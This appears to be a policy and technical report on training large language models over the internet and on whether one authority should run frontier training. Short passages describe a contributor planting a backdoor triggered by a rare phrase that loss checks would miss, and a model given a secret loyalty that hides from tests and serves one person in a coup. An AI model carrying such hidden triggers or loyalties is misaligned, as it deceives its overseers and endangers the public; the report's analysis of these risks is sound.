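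The researchers tested DiLoCo on models with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, a version of the loss that is lower when the model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same computation and an exchange at every step reached 15.30. A single site that made eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

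These were tiny models, and eight sites are far fewer than an internet-wide network would have. Epoch AI cites later tests in which moving from one site to eight worsened results as much as cutting the training computation by a third. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a central run to get the same result. So DiLoCo largely solves the bandwidth problem for a few well-equipped sites, but it needs more computation as more sites join.

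### Sending less in each exchange

Developers can shrink each update, mainly by rounding its numbers so that they take fewer bits (quantisation) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification).

*Covenant-72B* describes a run that combined both methods. Contributors divided their updates into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position in the chunk, so a chunk took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits, a 146-fold saving. Because contributors also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training at 32 bits would have required.

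Each exchange leaves out more than 98% of the numbers, but each machine stores what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.01 in every round, which is too small to make the top 64. If the machine carries over 95% of the unsent amount, as in the Covenant run, the stored change grows from 0.01 to 0.0195 and then to about 0.0285, and may eventually be large enough to send.

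The saving reduced the time that chips sat idle. Covenant's contributors calculated for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging data, so they were training about 94% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, the earlier run by Prime Intellect, machines calculated for about 38 minutes and exchanged data for 8.3 minutes, so they were training about 82% of the time, even though the model was a seventh of the size. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with only one form of compression, rounding to 8 bits.

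*Covenant-72B* gives bandwidth limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, but these figures call for some caution. At the stated compression, an update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed. The limits may apply to each chip's share of the connection rather than to a whole machine with eight chips.

### Splitting the model across machines

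DiLoCo and Covenant's method both require every contributor to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. He works for Macrocosmos, which is developing a competing approach, but his objection that few individuals could afford to join is fair.

The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. *Agora*, the system from Pluralis Research, works this way. The first machine runs a piece of text through its layers and sends the results to the next machine, and so on until the last machine calculates the loss. Error signals then travel back through the same machines, and each machine uses them to calculate how to change its own layers. Several machines hold copies of each group of layers, so text can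 take another path if one machine drops out.

This creates a new bandwidth problem, because the machines have to pass on results for every piece of text. In Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model, each layer passes 5,120 numbers per token to the next. A passage of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number comes to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. Pluralis cut the amount of data a hundredfold by building the layers so that their contributions always lie in a much smaller space. A machine can then send about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine can reconstruct the rest exactly. But this also restricts what the layers can learn. The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, compared with about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same shape.

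Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their weights in sync. Pluralis has them average a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background. An average can take up to five steps to arrive, and by then the machine's weights have changed. To keep those changes, the machine subtracts the weights it sent from the average and adds the difference to its current weights.

As models grow, communication between machines takes up a smaller share of training time. Epoch AI explains that doubling a model's width doubles the data that machines send each other but quadruples the calculation they do. A method that seems impractical for a small model can therefore be practical for a large one.

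Another way to reduce what each contributor has to hold is to avoid training the whole model on every machine, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) aim to do in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*. According to Epoch AI, their method applies to models made of many specialised parts, called experts, and assigns different experts to different machines.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, change the learning task by dividing a model into blocks and training each to recover the right text from a version with added noise. Each block learns to handle a different amount of noise, so a machine can train its block without waiting for error signals from the others. When people use the model, the blocks work in sequence to remove the noise.

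The evidence for BlockTrain is still very limited. Toth and Oprisa trained small models to predict Wikipedia text one byte at a time. Their best run, on a single chip, reached a loss of 1.359, close to the 1.32 of an ordinary model. A run over the public internet did worse, with a loss of 1.811. The 75.8-billion-parameter figure in their report comes from a test of running a model across several machines, not training one.

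### Faulty and dishonest contributors

Data centres have failures too. *Agora* cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. But Meta could replace a broken chip with an identical one, while a contributor on the internet may leave for good without warning or deliberately send a harmful update.

Covenant's network scores the updates before using them. A program called a validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one contributor's update and measures again. If the loss falls, the update helped. The validator also checks whether the update helps more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. It should, so a contributor whose update helps more on the other text may have copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. The system also scales the updates so no one can dominate the average by sending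 very large numbers. On average, 24.4 contributors sent updates each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them.

Testing the loss works well against laziness and crude sabotage. It would be weaker against a contributor who trained the model normally but also taught it to misbehave after a rare phrase, because small samples of ordinary text would seldom contain the phrase.

Pluralis relies more on screening machines before they join. A central service tests each machine's memory and connection and verifies that it is running unmodified software. The service then issues a signed credential that expires, so Pluralis can remove a machine by not renewing its credential. The system also drops machines that fail two averaging rounds out of three. In trials with a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

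Both systems therefore keep some central parts, and who should run them is a question of governance. These parts can also be a technical weakness. Templar's *checkpoint one* lists validator stability among the problems of a run on the network that later trained Covenant-72B. One leading validator stored the copies of the model that latecomers needed to join.

### What the main runs produced

INTELLECT-1 showed in 2024 that the approach could work for a model with 10 billion parameters. Up to 14 approved participants took part at once, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips between them. In tests by Covenant's developers, the finished model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects where guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. Training over the internet may not explain INTELLECT-1's weak results, though, because Epoch AI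 rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with a similar amount of computation at around the same time.

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, was a big advance. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point, with a limit of 20 in any round. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The developers had to extend the training schedule when fewer people took part than expected.

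Covenant-72B's developers compared it with two models trained on conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending for a passage, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. After further training for conversation, it was much better than K2 at following precise instructions (64.7% against 45.5%) but much worse at school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%).

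These results show that a decentralised run can produce a useful large model. We can't use them to measure how much training over the internet reduced quality, because the models learned from different data. Covenant's final training phase also included exercises in following instructions, which can raise test scores. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and better training data has become available since. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

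Pluralis made a cleaner comparison between training over the internet and training in a conventional cluster. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, it trained its 8-billion-parameter model over the internet on 500 billion tokens. People contributed 330 machines over the course of the run, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Pluralis also trained a reference model in a conventional cluster, with the same data and compression. The internet model ended with a loss of 2.41, and the reference model's loss was slightly lower.

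This comparison isolates the effects of unreliable machines and slow connections. It doesn't measure the effect of compression, because both models used it. The developers also ran the reference model for only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. *Agora* evaluates the run by its loss instead of benchmark scores, so the finished model is hard to rank against others. When many machines left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. For each unit of computing capacity, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

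Pluralis itself supplied much of the hardware. It trained alone for the first 5,000 steps and always ran the first and last parts of the model on its own machines. At the run's peak, the machines for those two parts provided 30% of the network's computing capacity, and Pluralis ran another 20 machines for the middle of the model. It admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which were never admitted.

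A training run with more participants can still process less data. In 2025, Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that this run processed only 36.6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the 330 machines processed in 2026.

### Two claims above 100 billion parameters

Parameter counts can mislead in the same way. Cruz calls Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, the largest pretraining run over the open internet. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 parts, made three copies of each part, and put each copy on a single older A100 chip in one of five American data centres. The system trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data-centre cluster.

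Orion-100B trained for only about two days, on 1.1 billion tokens, before Macrocosmos stopped it to save money. A model of that size needs 2 trillion tokens, by the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which would take seven years at Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens a second. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it is useful as one, but it didn't produce a finished model. Outsiders couldn't join, so it is closer to distributed training by one company than to decentralised training.

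A system called DiLoCoX is said to have trained an even larger model, with 107 billion parameters. 0G, which promotes it, says its communication is 357 times as efficient as ordinary averaging, but ordinary averaging barely works on slow links, so the figure doesn't show how close the system comes to a data centre. In its own comparison, 0G describes DiLoCoX as a training framework and credits Covenant with producing a working model that people can download. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralised training in late 2025, after DiLoCoX had appeared, and didn't include it among the largest decentralised pretraining runs. Without independent evidence of how long the model trained and who owned the machines, the 107 billion parameters shouldn't count as a record for decentralised training.

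All these runs can be compared by their training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is measured in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run known when it appeared in 2025.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's computation compared with this run |
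|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 times |

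Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for its 8-billion-parameter run, a little above the rule's estimate. Pluralis-13B was a test of new software in September. The table omits DiLoCoX because the calculation needs a token count. The gap to today's frontier is probably wider than the table shows, since models such as GPT-6 Astra likely used more computation than Grok 4.

### Post-training is easier to spread out

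Reinforcement learning suits distant computers better than pretraining does. Much of the work is generating answers for the training program to score, which machines can do without constantly exchanging updates. They can also use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines helped post-train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

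Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that the developer post-trained entirely on its own network of computers connected over the internet. The project started from an existing model with 36 billion parameters so, like Prime Intellect's earlier one, it depended on someone else's pretraining. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that a developer who can get a cluster may still prefer one.

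### How far internet training could scale

Epoch AI thinks a frontier-sized run over the internet is technically feasible. It estimates that stronger compression alone could have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times as large. A model that size would also have needed about eight times as much text, so training it would have taken about 64 times the computation. Developers haven't tested all the methods at that size or in combination, and Epoch AI expects some to fail.

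Finding enough computers may be harder. The computation used in decentralised runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and late 2025, or roughly 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in about five and a half years.

To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other networks have gathered. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network suggests how much hardware people might assemble if they were paid. Its machines can't train AI models, but they and their buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money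 spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large. It says the present growth of 20-fold a year could last another three to six years, but this seems too long, since even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years at that rate. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up with the frontier this decade in any case.

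Results since then give little reason to expect faster progress. If growth continued at 20-fold a year, the largest run should grow more than fourfold in six months. But Pluralis's run in September 2026, six months after Covenant-72B, used about a hundredth as much computation as Covenant. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that trained Covenant-72B. If that model used all its parameters on every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant.

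Long, who leads Pluralis's research and has an interest in the outcome, argued in 2024 that paid networks could eventually gather more computing power than any company. In late 2025, Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of that total. But most of these chips belong to owners who have other uses for them, so a network would have to pay those owners enough to contribute them. It would also need more chips than a data centre does, because it uses them less efficiently.

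Decentralised training could matter even if it stays a few years behind the frontier. Independent groups could use it to produce fairly capable open-weight models without a large company's permission and outside any rule that relies on finding large data centres.

### Ten gigawatts for a single owner

A company that can build its own network faces a much easier problem. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run in which one company would own 23 data centres across the eastern United States. The company would build them near gas power plants with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity and connect them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. In about 100 days, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4's.

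In this design, the links would be fast enough for the sites to average their gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so they wouldn't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI imagines training a model with 72 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B, on a new batch of text about every 5 seconds. The links would carry 6 petabits a second, 60 million times as much as the home connection in the earlier example, so each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchanges, the run would take at most 5% longer.

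Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The company would still need permits in many states, and each long link could fail. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer large single sites and to spread out when they can't get enough power in one place.

Distance by itself does little to prevent a frontier training run. A rich company can buy fast links and keep all its chips busy, while independent contributors have to accept slower connections, heavier compression and machines that join and leave during training. Improvements in low-communication training may help both, since a company can also use it to connect its own data centres more cheaply.

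## Should a single authority run the largest training?

A few companies now decide for themselves how to run frontier training. Some people want one body to take over the runs, either a national government or an institution that many countries set up by treaty. It could hold all the largest runs to the same safety rules and stop them when necessary. But its leaders would have more power than any AI company has today, and if one country ran it, others might try to sabotage it.

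### Three kinds of proposal

The best-known call for a national project came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes its recommendation of "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Cowan's *The Soldier's Servant* adds that the commission asked for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission also wanted the work to have the DX rating, a military priority that puts an order ahead of all others in a supplier's queue. It would therefore have worked through existing companies, whereas critics often have in mind a stronger version in which the government gathers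 chips and researchers at its own site.

Others want the public to own AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a national investment fund that would take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If all shares carried equal votes, the fund could block shareholders' decisions but would need at least one more vote to pass its own. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Neither plan would prevent other companies from training frontier models.

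*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only an international consortium be allowed to carry out training runs above a limit, and suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would ban all other runs above the limit, order cloud providers to block them and keep track of specialised chips. The limit would have allowed Covenant-72B, which used about half that much computation, but not Grok 4, which used around 500 times the limit. The limit would have to fall over time because better methods get more out of the same computation.

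MAGIC would also change how people build AI. As an example of a safer approach, the proposal mentions Cognitive Emulation, which came from Conjecture, where Miotti worked. Researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to make them bounded and easier to interpret. They would move on to more capable models only after showing that the current ones were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that their safer designs couldn't compete with ordinary models trained with more computation. They want a monopoly partly because customers would otherwise choose the stronger systems.

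The three kinds of proposal would distribute the five powers over training differently. For the first two, the table shows strong versions.

| Power | National project | Public ownership | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | The government, with chips it buys or requisitions | Company managers, who answer to the state as owner | MAGIC alone, above the limit |
| Choose data and aims | The government and its contractors | Managers, within the owner's instructions | MAGIC's researchers, with orders to put safety first |
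| Hold the weights | The government or its contractors | The company | MAGIC, on an isolated site |
| Stop a run | The government, for its own runs | The state, at companies it controls | MAGIC at its own site, member states elsewhere |
| Decide who uses the model | The government | The company, unless the owner overrules it | MAGIC, which shares the benefits among members |

### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project

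US President Trump set up the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through what Common Dreams identifies as Executive Order 14363. According to the news and commentary site CAFE, the order calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the mission's stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery.

Genesis combines resources from the Department of Energy and large technology companies. It may give officials a large say in the research they sponsor, but it leaves all five powers over the leading commercial models with the companies. Almost a year after the order, OpenAI still decided for itself how to train GPT-6 Astra and when to release it. A commentary in the South China Morning Post calls the government a tenant in Genesis, whereas it was the owner in the Manhattan Project.

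The Manhattan Project was far more centralised than AI development is. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government began the project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. Private contractors took part, but under federal direction. The Federation of American Scientists considers secrecy the project's overriding feature. AI companies, by contrast, started the work themselves and earn money by getting as many people as possible to use their AI.

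In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer to investors.

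The comparison also fails on "surety", the US military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard nuclear warheads, whereas AI companies sell access to their models. Gibbons concludes that corporate goodwill isn't enough and that binding rules should cover every developer. Her argument supports more public control over the decisions, but a government could have that control without running the training.

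*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw on nuclear history, on subjects ranging from international agreements to domestic safety rules. In *Who should own AI?* (2026), the economics columnist Khanna objects that a government can fence off a reactor, but AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good objection to controlling all AI, but a weaker one to controlling the largest training runs, because they need scarce chips in numbers that are hard to hide.

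### Would one project race less?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It was written by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, which calls it a rough research note. The paper considers the effects on racing, power and security.

Developers who fear that a competitor will overtake them have a reason to shorten safety testing. A single Western project would have no Western competitor, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought expects some safety benefit from this, but possibly a small one. Regulation could also restrain competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may sell more if customers can tell that their models are safer.

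The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might develop AI faster and increase its lead. If the lead grew from six months to a year, the project could pause for nine months at a dangerous stage and still be ahead. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large project could also suffer from bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a big lead.

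Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to win that race could start it. MAGIC would avoid this if both countries joined, but Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to it.

### Five developers or one?

Even without a race, having fewer developers could reduce the chance that one of them acts recklessly. Suppose five developers work independently, and each has a 5% chance of taking a reckless step within a certain period, such as training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Each has a 95% chance of avoiding it, so the chance that at least one takes the step is

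1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

That is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project as careful as each of the five. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

The advantage shrinks if the risks are correlated. Developers use similar methods, hire each other's staff and feel the same competitive pressure. If all five always made the same choice, the risk would be 5% however many there were. More realistically, suppose conditions are calm 80% of the time, when each developer has a 1% chance of a reckless step, and there is an intense race the other 20% of the time, when each has a 21% chance. The average for each developer is still 5%:

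0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

The chance that at least one of the five takes the step is now about 5% in calm conditions and 69% in a race, or 18% overall. On these numbers, governments could get most of the benefit of a merger by preventing the race, because five developers in calm conditions would be about as safe as the single project.

The single project may also be less careful than the companies it replaces. It would have no rival with the expertise and motive to expose its mistakes, and its leaders might believe that the country's survival depended on them. It would be as risky as five independent developers together if its chance of a reckless step were 23%, about four and a half times each developer's chance. In the example with correlated risks, 18% would be enough. A reckless step might also do more damage, because the project would have everyone's chips.

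A national project also leaves foreign developers in place. If the United States and China each had one project, and their rivalry raised each project's risk to 12%, the chance of at least one reckless step would be 1 − 0.88², again about 23%, so going from five projects to two would not have lowered the risk. The calculation supports a worldwide monopoly better than a national one, provided the monopoly remains careful.

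### Stopping a run and protecting the weights

A single authority could stop every frontier run with one decision. Each company now decides for itself whether to pause, so OpenAI's pause in August 2026 didn't bind Anthropic. MAGIC could halt all work above its limit if it found signs of a dangerous ability, and no competitor could lawfully take advantage of the delay.

But having the power to stop training doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it in time, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack showed. If one organisation did all frontier training, a similar failure could affect all of it. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider splitting MAGIC into a network of fewer than ten laboratories, mainly to encourage different scientific approaches. The split might also limit such damage, but they acknowledge that it would make security and control harder.

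Security against theft involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money for protecting them. MAGIC would keep sensitive systems off the internet, divide scientists into separate groups, check their backgrounds, and make revealing secrets punishable by prison. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of secrecy maintained from 1942 to 1946. However, Soviet spies inside the project obtained important information about the bomb.

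The single project would also be a more valuable target, since anyone who stole its weights would have the best model in the world. Forethought expects attacks on it to be more serious and perhaps to start earlier, before its defences are ready. The project would probably keep out criminals and minor powers, but China would have the skill to attack it and a stronger reason to try. The usual reply is that several companies would be even easier to steal from. Forethought answers that the government could provide strong security for several projects or require them to pay for it, but admits it isn't expert enough to be sure this would work.

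### Who could seize power through a single project?

Forethought's main objection is that a small group could use the project to take permanent control of a country. It gives several reasons why one project would make such a coup easier:

- Its leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers.
- They could more easily give a model a secret loyalty, meaning that it would behave normally but serve a particular person when it mattered. Fewer outside experts would be in a position to discover this.
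- The project would work closely with the government, so there would be fewer independent centres of power to resist.

A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous if the government used the model in the armed forces and ministries. Soldiers and officials can refuse to help with a coup, but AI systems doing their jobs might not refuse. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the loyalty, for the same reason that developers can't yet verify a capable model's goals. Supporters of plural AI, who want many independent systems to check one another, consider this risk a decisive argument against a single project.

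A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of what losing independent developers would mean. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, and if the government had owned Anthropic, there would have been no separate company to refuse. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, Anthropic's contract ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Officials considered invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. When Anthropic refused to give way, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a supply chain risk. Gibbons notes that courts have since deemed the designation unlawful.

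People who favour public control can reply that no one elected Anthropic, and Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military decisions. Competition between companies also provided only limited protection. On the day the deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included the same two restrictions. But OpenAI also accepted language about "any lawful purpose" that seemed to contradict them.

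Supporters of a single project could also add restraints. Forethought suggests that the project publish its risk analyses, let many companies adapt and sell its models, and be forbidden to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. But Forethought doubts these restraints would work as well as real competitors. A project with enormous power could ignore its own rules, while a company with rivals may lose customers if it neglects them.

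Keeping several companies doesn't remove the danger either, because one of them might automate its research and get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. To prevent this, Forethought suggests that governments require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computation as its best.

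An international body would be harder for one government to capture, because other members could object. Hausenloy and colleagues explain how MAGIC's members would share the benefits, but not how they would vote or remove its leaders. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, so the same organisation would develop this AI and help police its potential competitors.

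### Would other countries attack it?

A single project might also provoke an attack before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

They argue that China would have a reason to stop such a project. If the United States built superintelligence and controlled it, China would be at America's mercy, and if the United States lost control, China would still be in danger. Satellites could see a large site in the American desert, and many of the best researchers there would have to be Chinese nationals.

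China could begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think building underground would offer little protection. It would cost several hundred billion dollars and take three to five times as long, which would give saboteurs more time.

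"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the major powers can already threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep the standoff stable, it proposes making each side's likely responses clear, placing data centres far from cities and allowing some transparency about what happens there. The aim is to deter any country from seeking an AI monopoly by making it expect others to sabotage the attempt.

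Much of this argument would also apply to companies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects", and the companies' data centres are just as easy to see. A rival would care about what a project could build, whoever owned it. Still, a government that announced it was seeking a monopoly would make its intentions much clearer than a company that sells chatbots would.

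MAIM may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and disrupt it, though countries could improve both abilities. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that sabotage could escalate towards nuclear war, especially if some leaders hadn't understood the threat in advance. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. These problems make MAIM a worse plan for keeping the peace, but they also make a national project more dangerous, because a rival could still attack it even if deterrence failed.

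Supporters could reply that rivals should be invited to join. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international version, but note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. They compare the international version to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to put atomic energy under an international authority.

### The argument over nationalisation

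Public ownership of AI companies became a serious subject in American politics in 2026. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them. He considers this a question of sovereignty, because a few owners he regards as untrustworthy control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. He points out that some of the companies' own researchers think AI could kill everyone. The US Constitution is an obvious obstacle, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

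Ackerman also attacks a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a limit on one regulatory power doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company shouldn't have much influence over where that limit is set.

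Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and government shareholdings or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft". He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. If the government owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support, and politics would influence those choices. He also sees a danger to free speech. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

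Soft nationalisation has support on both the left and the right. Thierer cites reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed shareholdings or profit-sharing with AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* notes that the government had already taken 10% of the chip maker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel.

Khanna was responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued for nationalising parts of the industry. They worried about catastrophic misuse and about a few companies turning economic power into political power. They also thought the public should share in the profits, since it had paid for much of the early research and produced the data.

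Khanna replies that the case for state ownership is strongest for frontier models, weaker for chips and data centres, and weakest for the thousands of small companies that build applications. Even for frontier models, he thinks state ownership would probably make AI safer but also slower to develop and less capable. He would prefer the state to be a referee. His warning about slower progress won't persuade people who think AI is developing too fast, because they would see slower progress as a benefit.

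The government could give the public a share of AI profits without controlling training. A tax or non-voting shares could fund a public dividend, and either would be simpler than nationalising the companies. Government ownership could also weaken safety regulation, since a government that earned money from a model's sales would have a reason to approve the model. The case for nationalisation therefore depends on whether the government needs to direct the companies.

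### How much has to be central?

Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but its tentative best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It acknowledges that this guess could be wrong if only a single project would be secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China couldn't speed up in response. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more political danger in return for fewer AI projects.

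High training costs reduce the number of developers, but Forethought isn't convinced that they will leave only one, as some people expect. If developing a leading system costs $10 billion and the market for it is worth $25 billion, two developers who split the market would each take in $12.5 billion and still cover their costs. Governments could also work through contracts with several companies, or build public laboratories without exclusive rights.

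Forethought thinks how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. It suggests a single project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares models close to its best with private companies, which could adapt and sell them. The project would control which large runs started, but not everything people did with the results. Alternatively, several developers could continue training models, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one.

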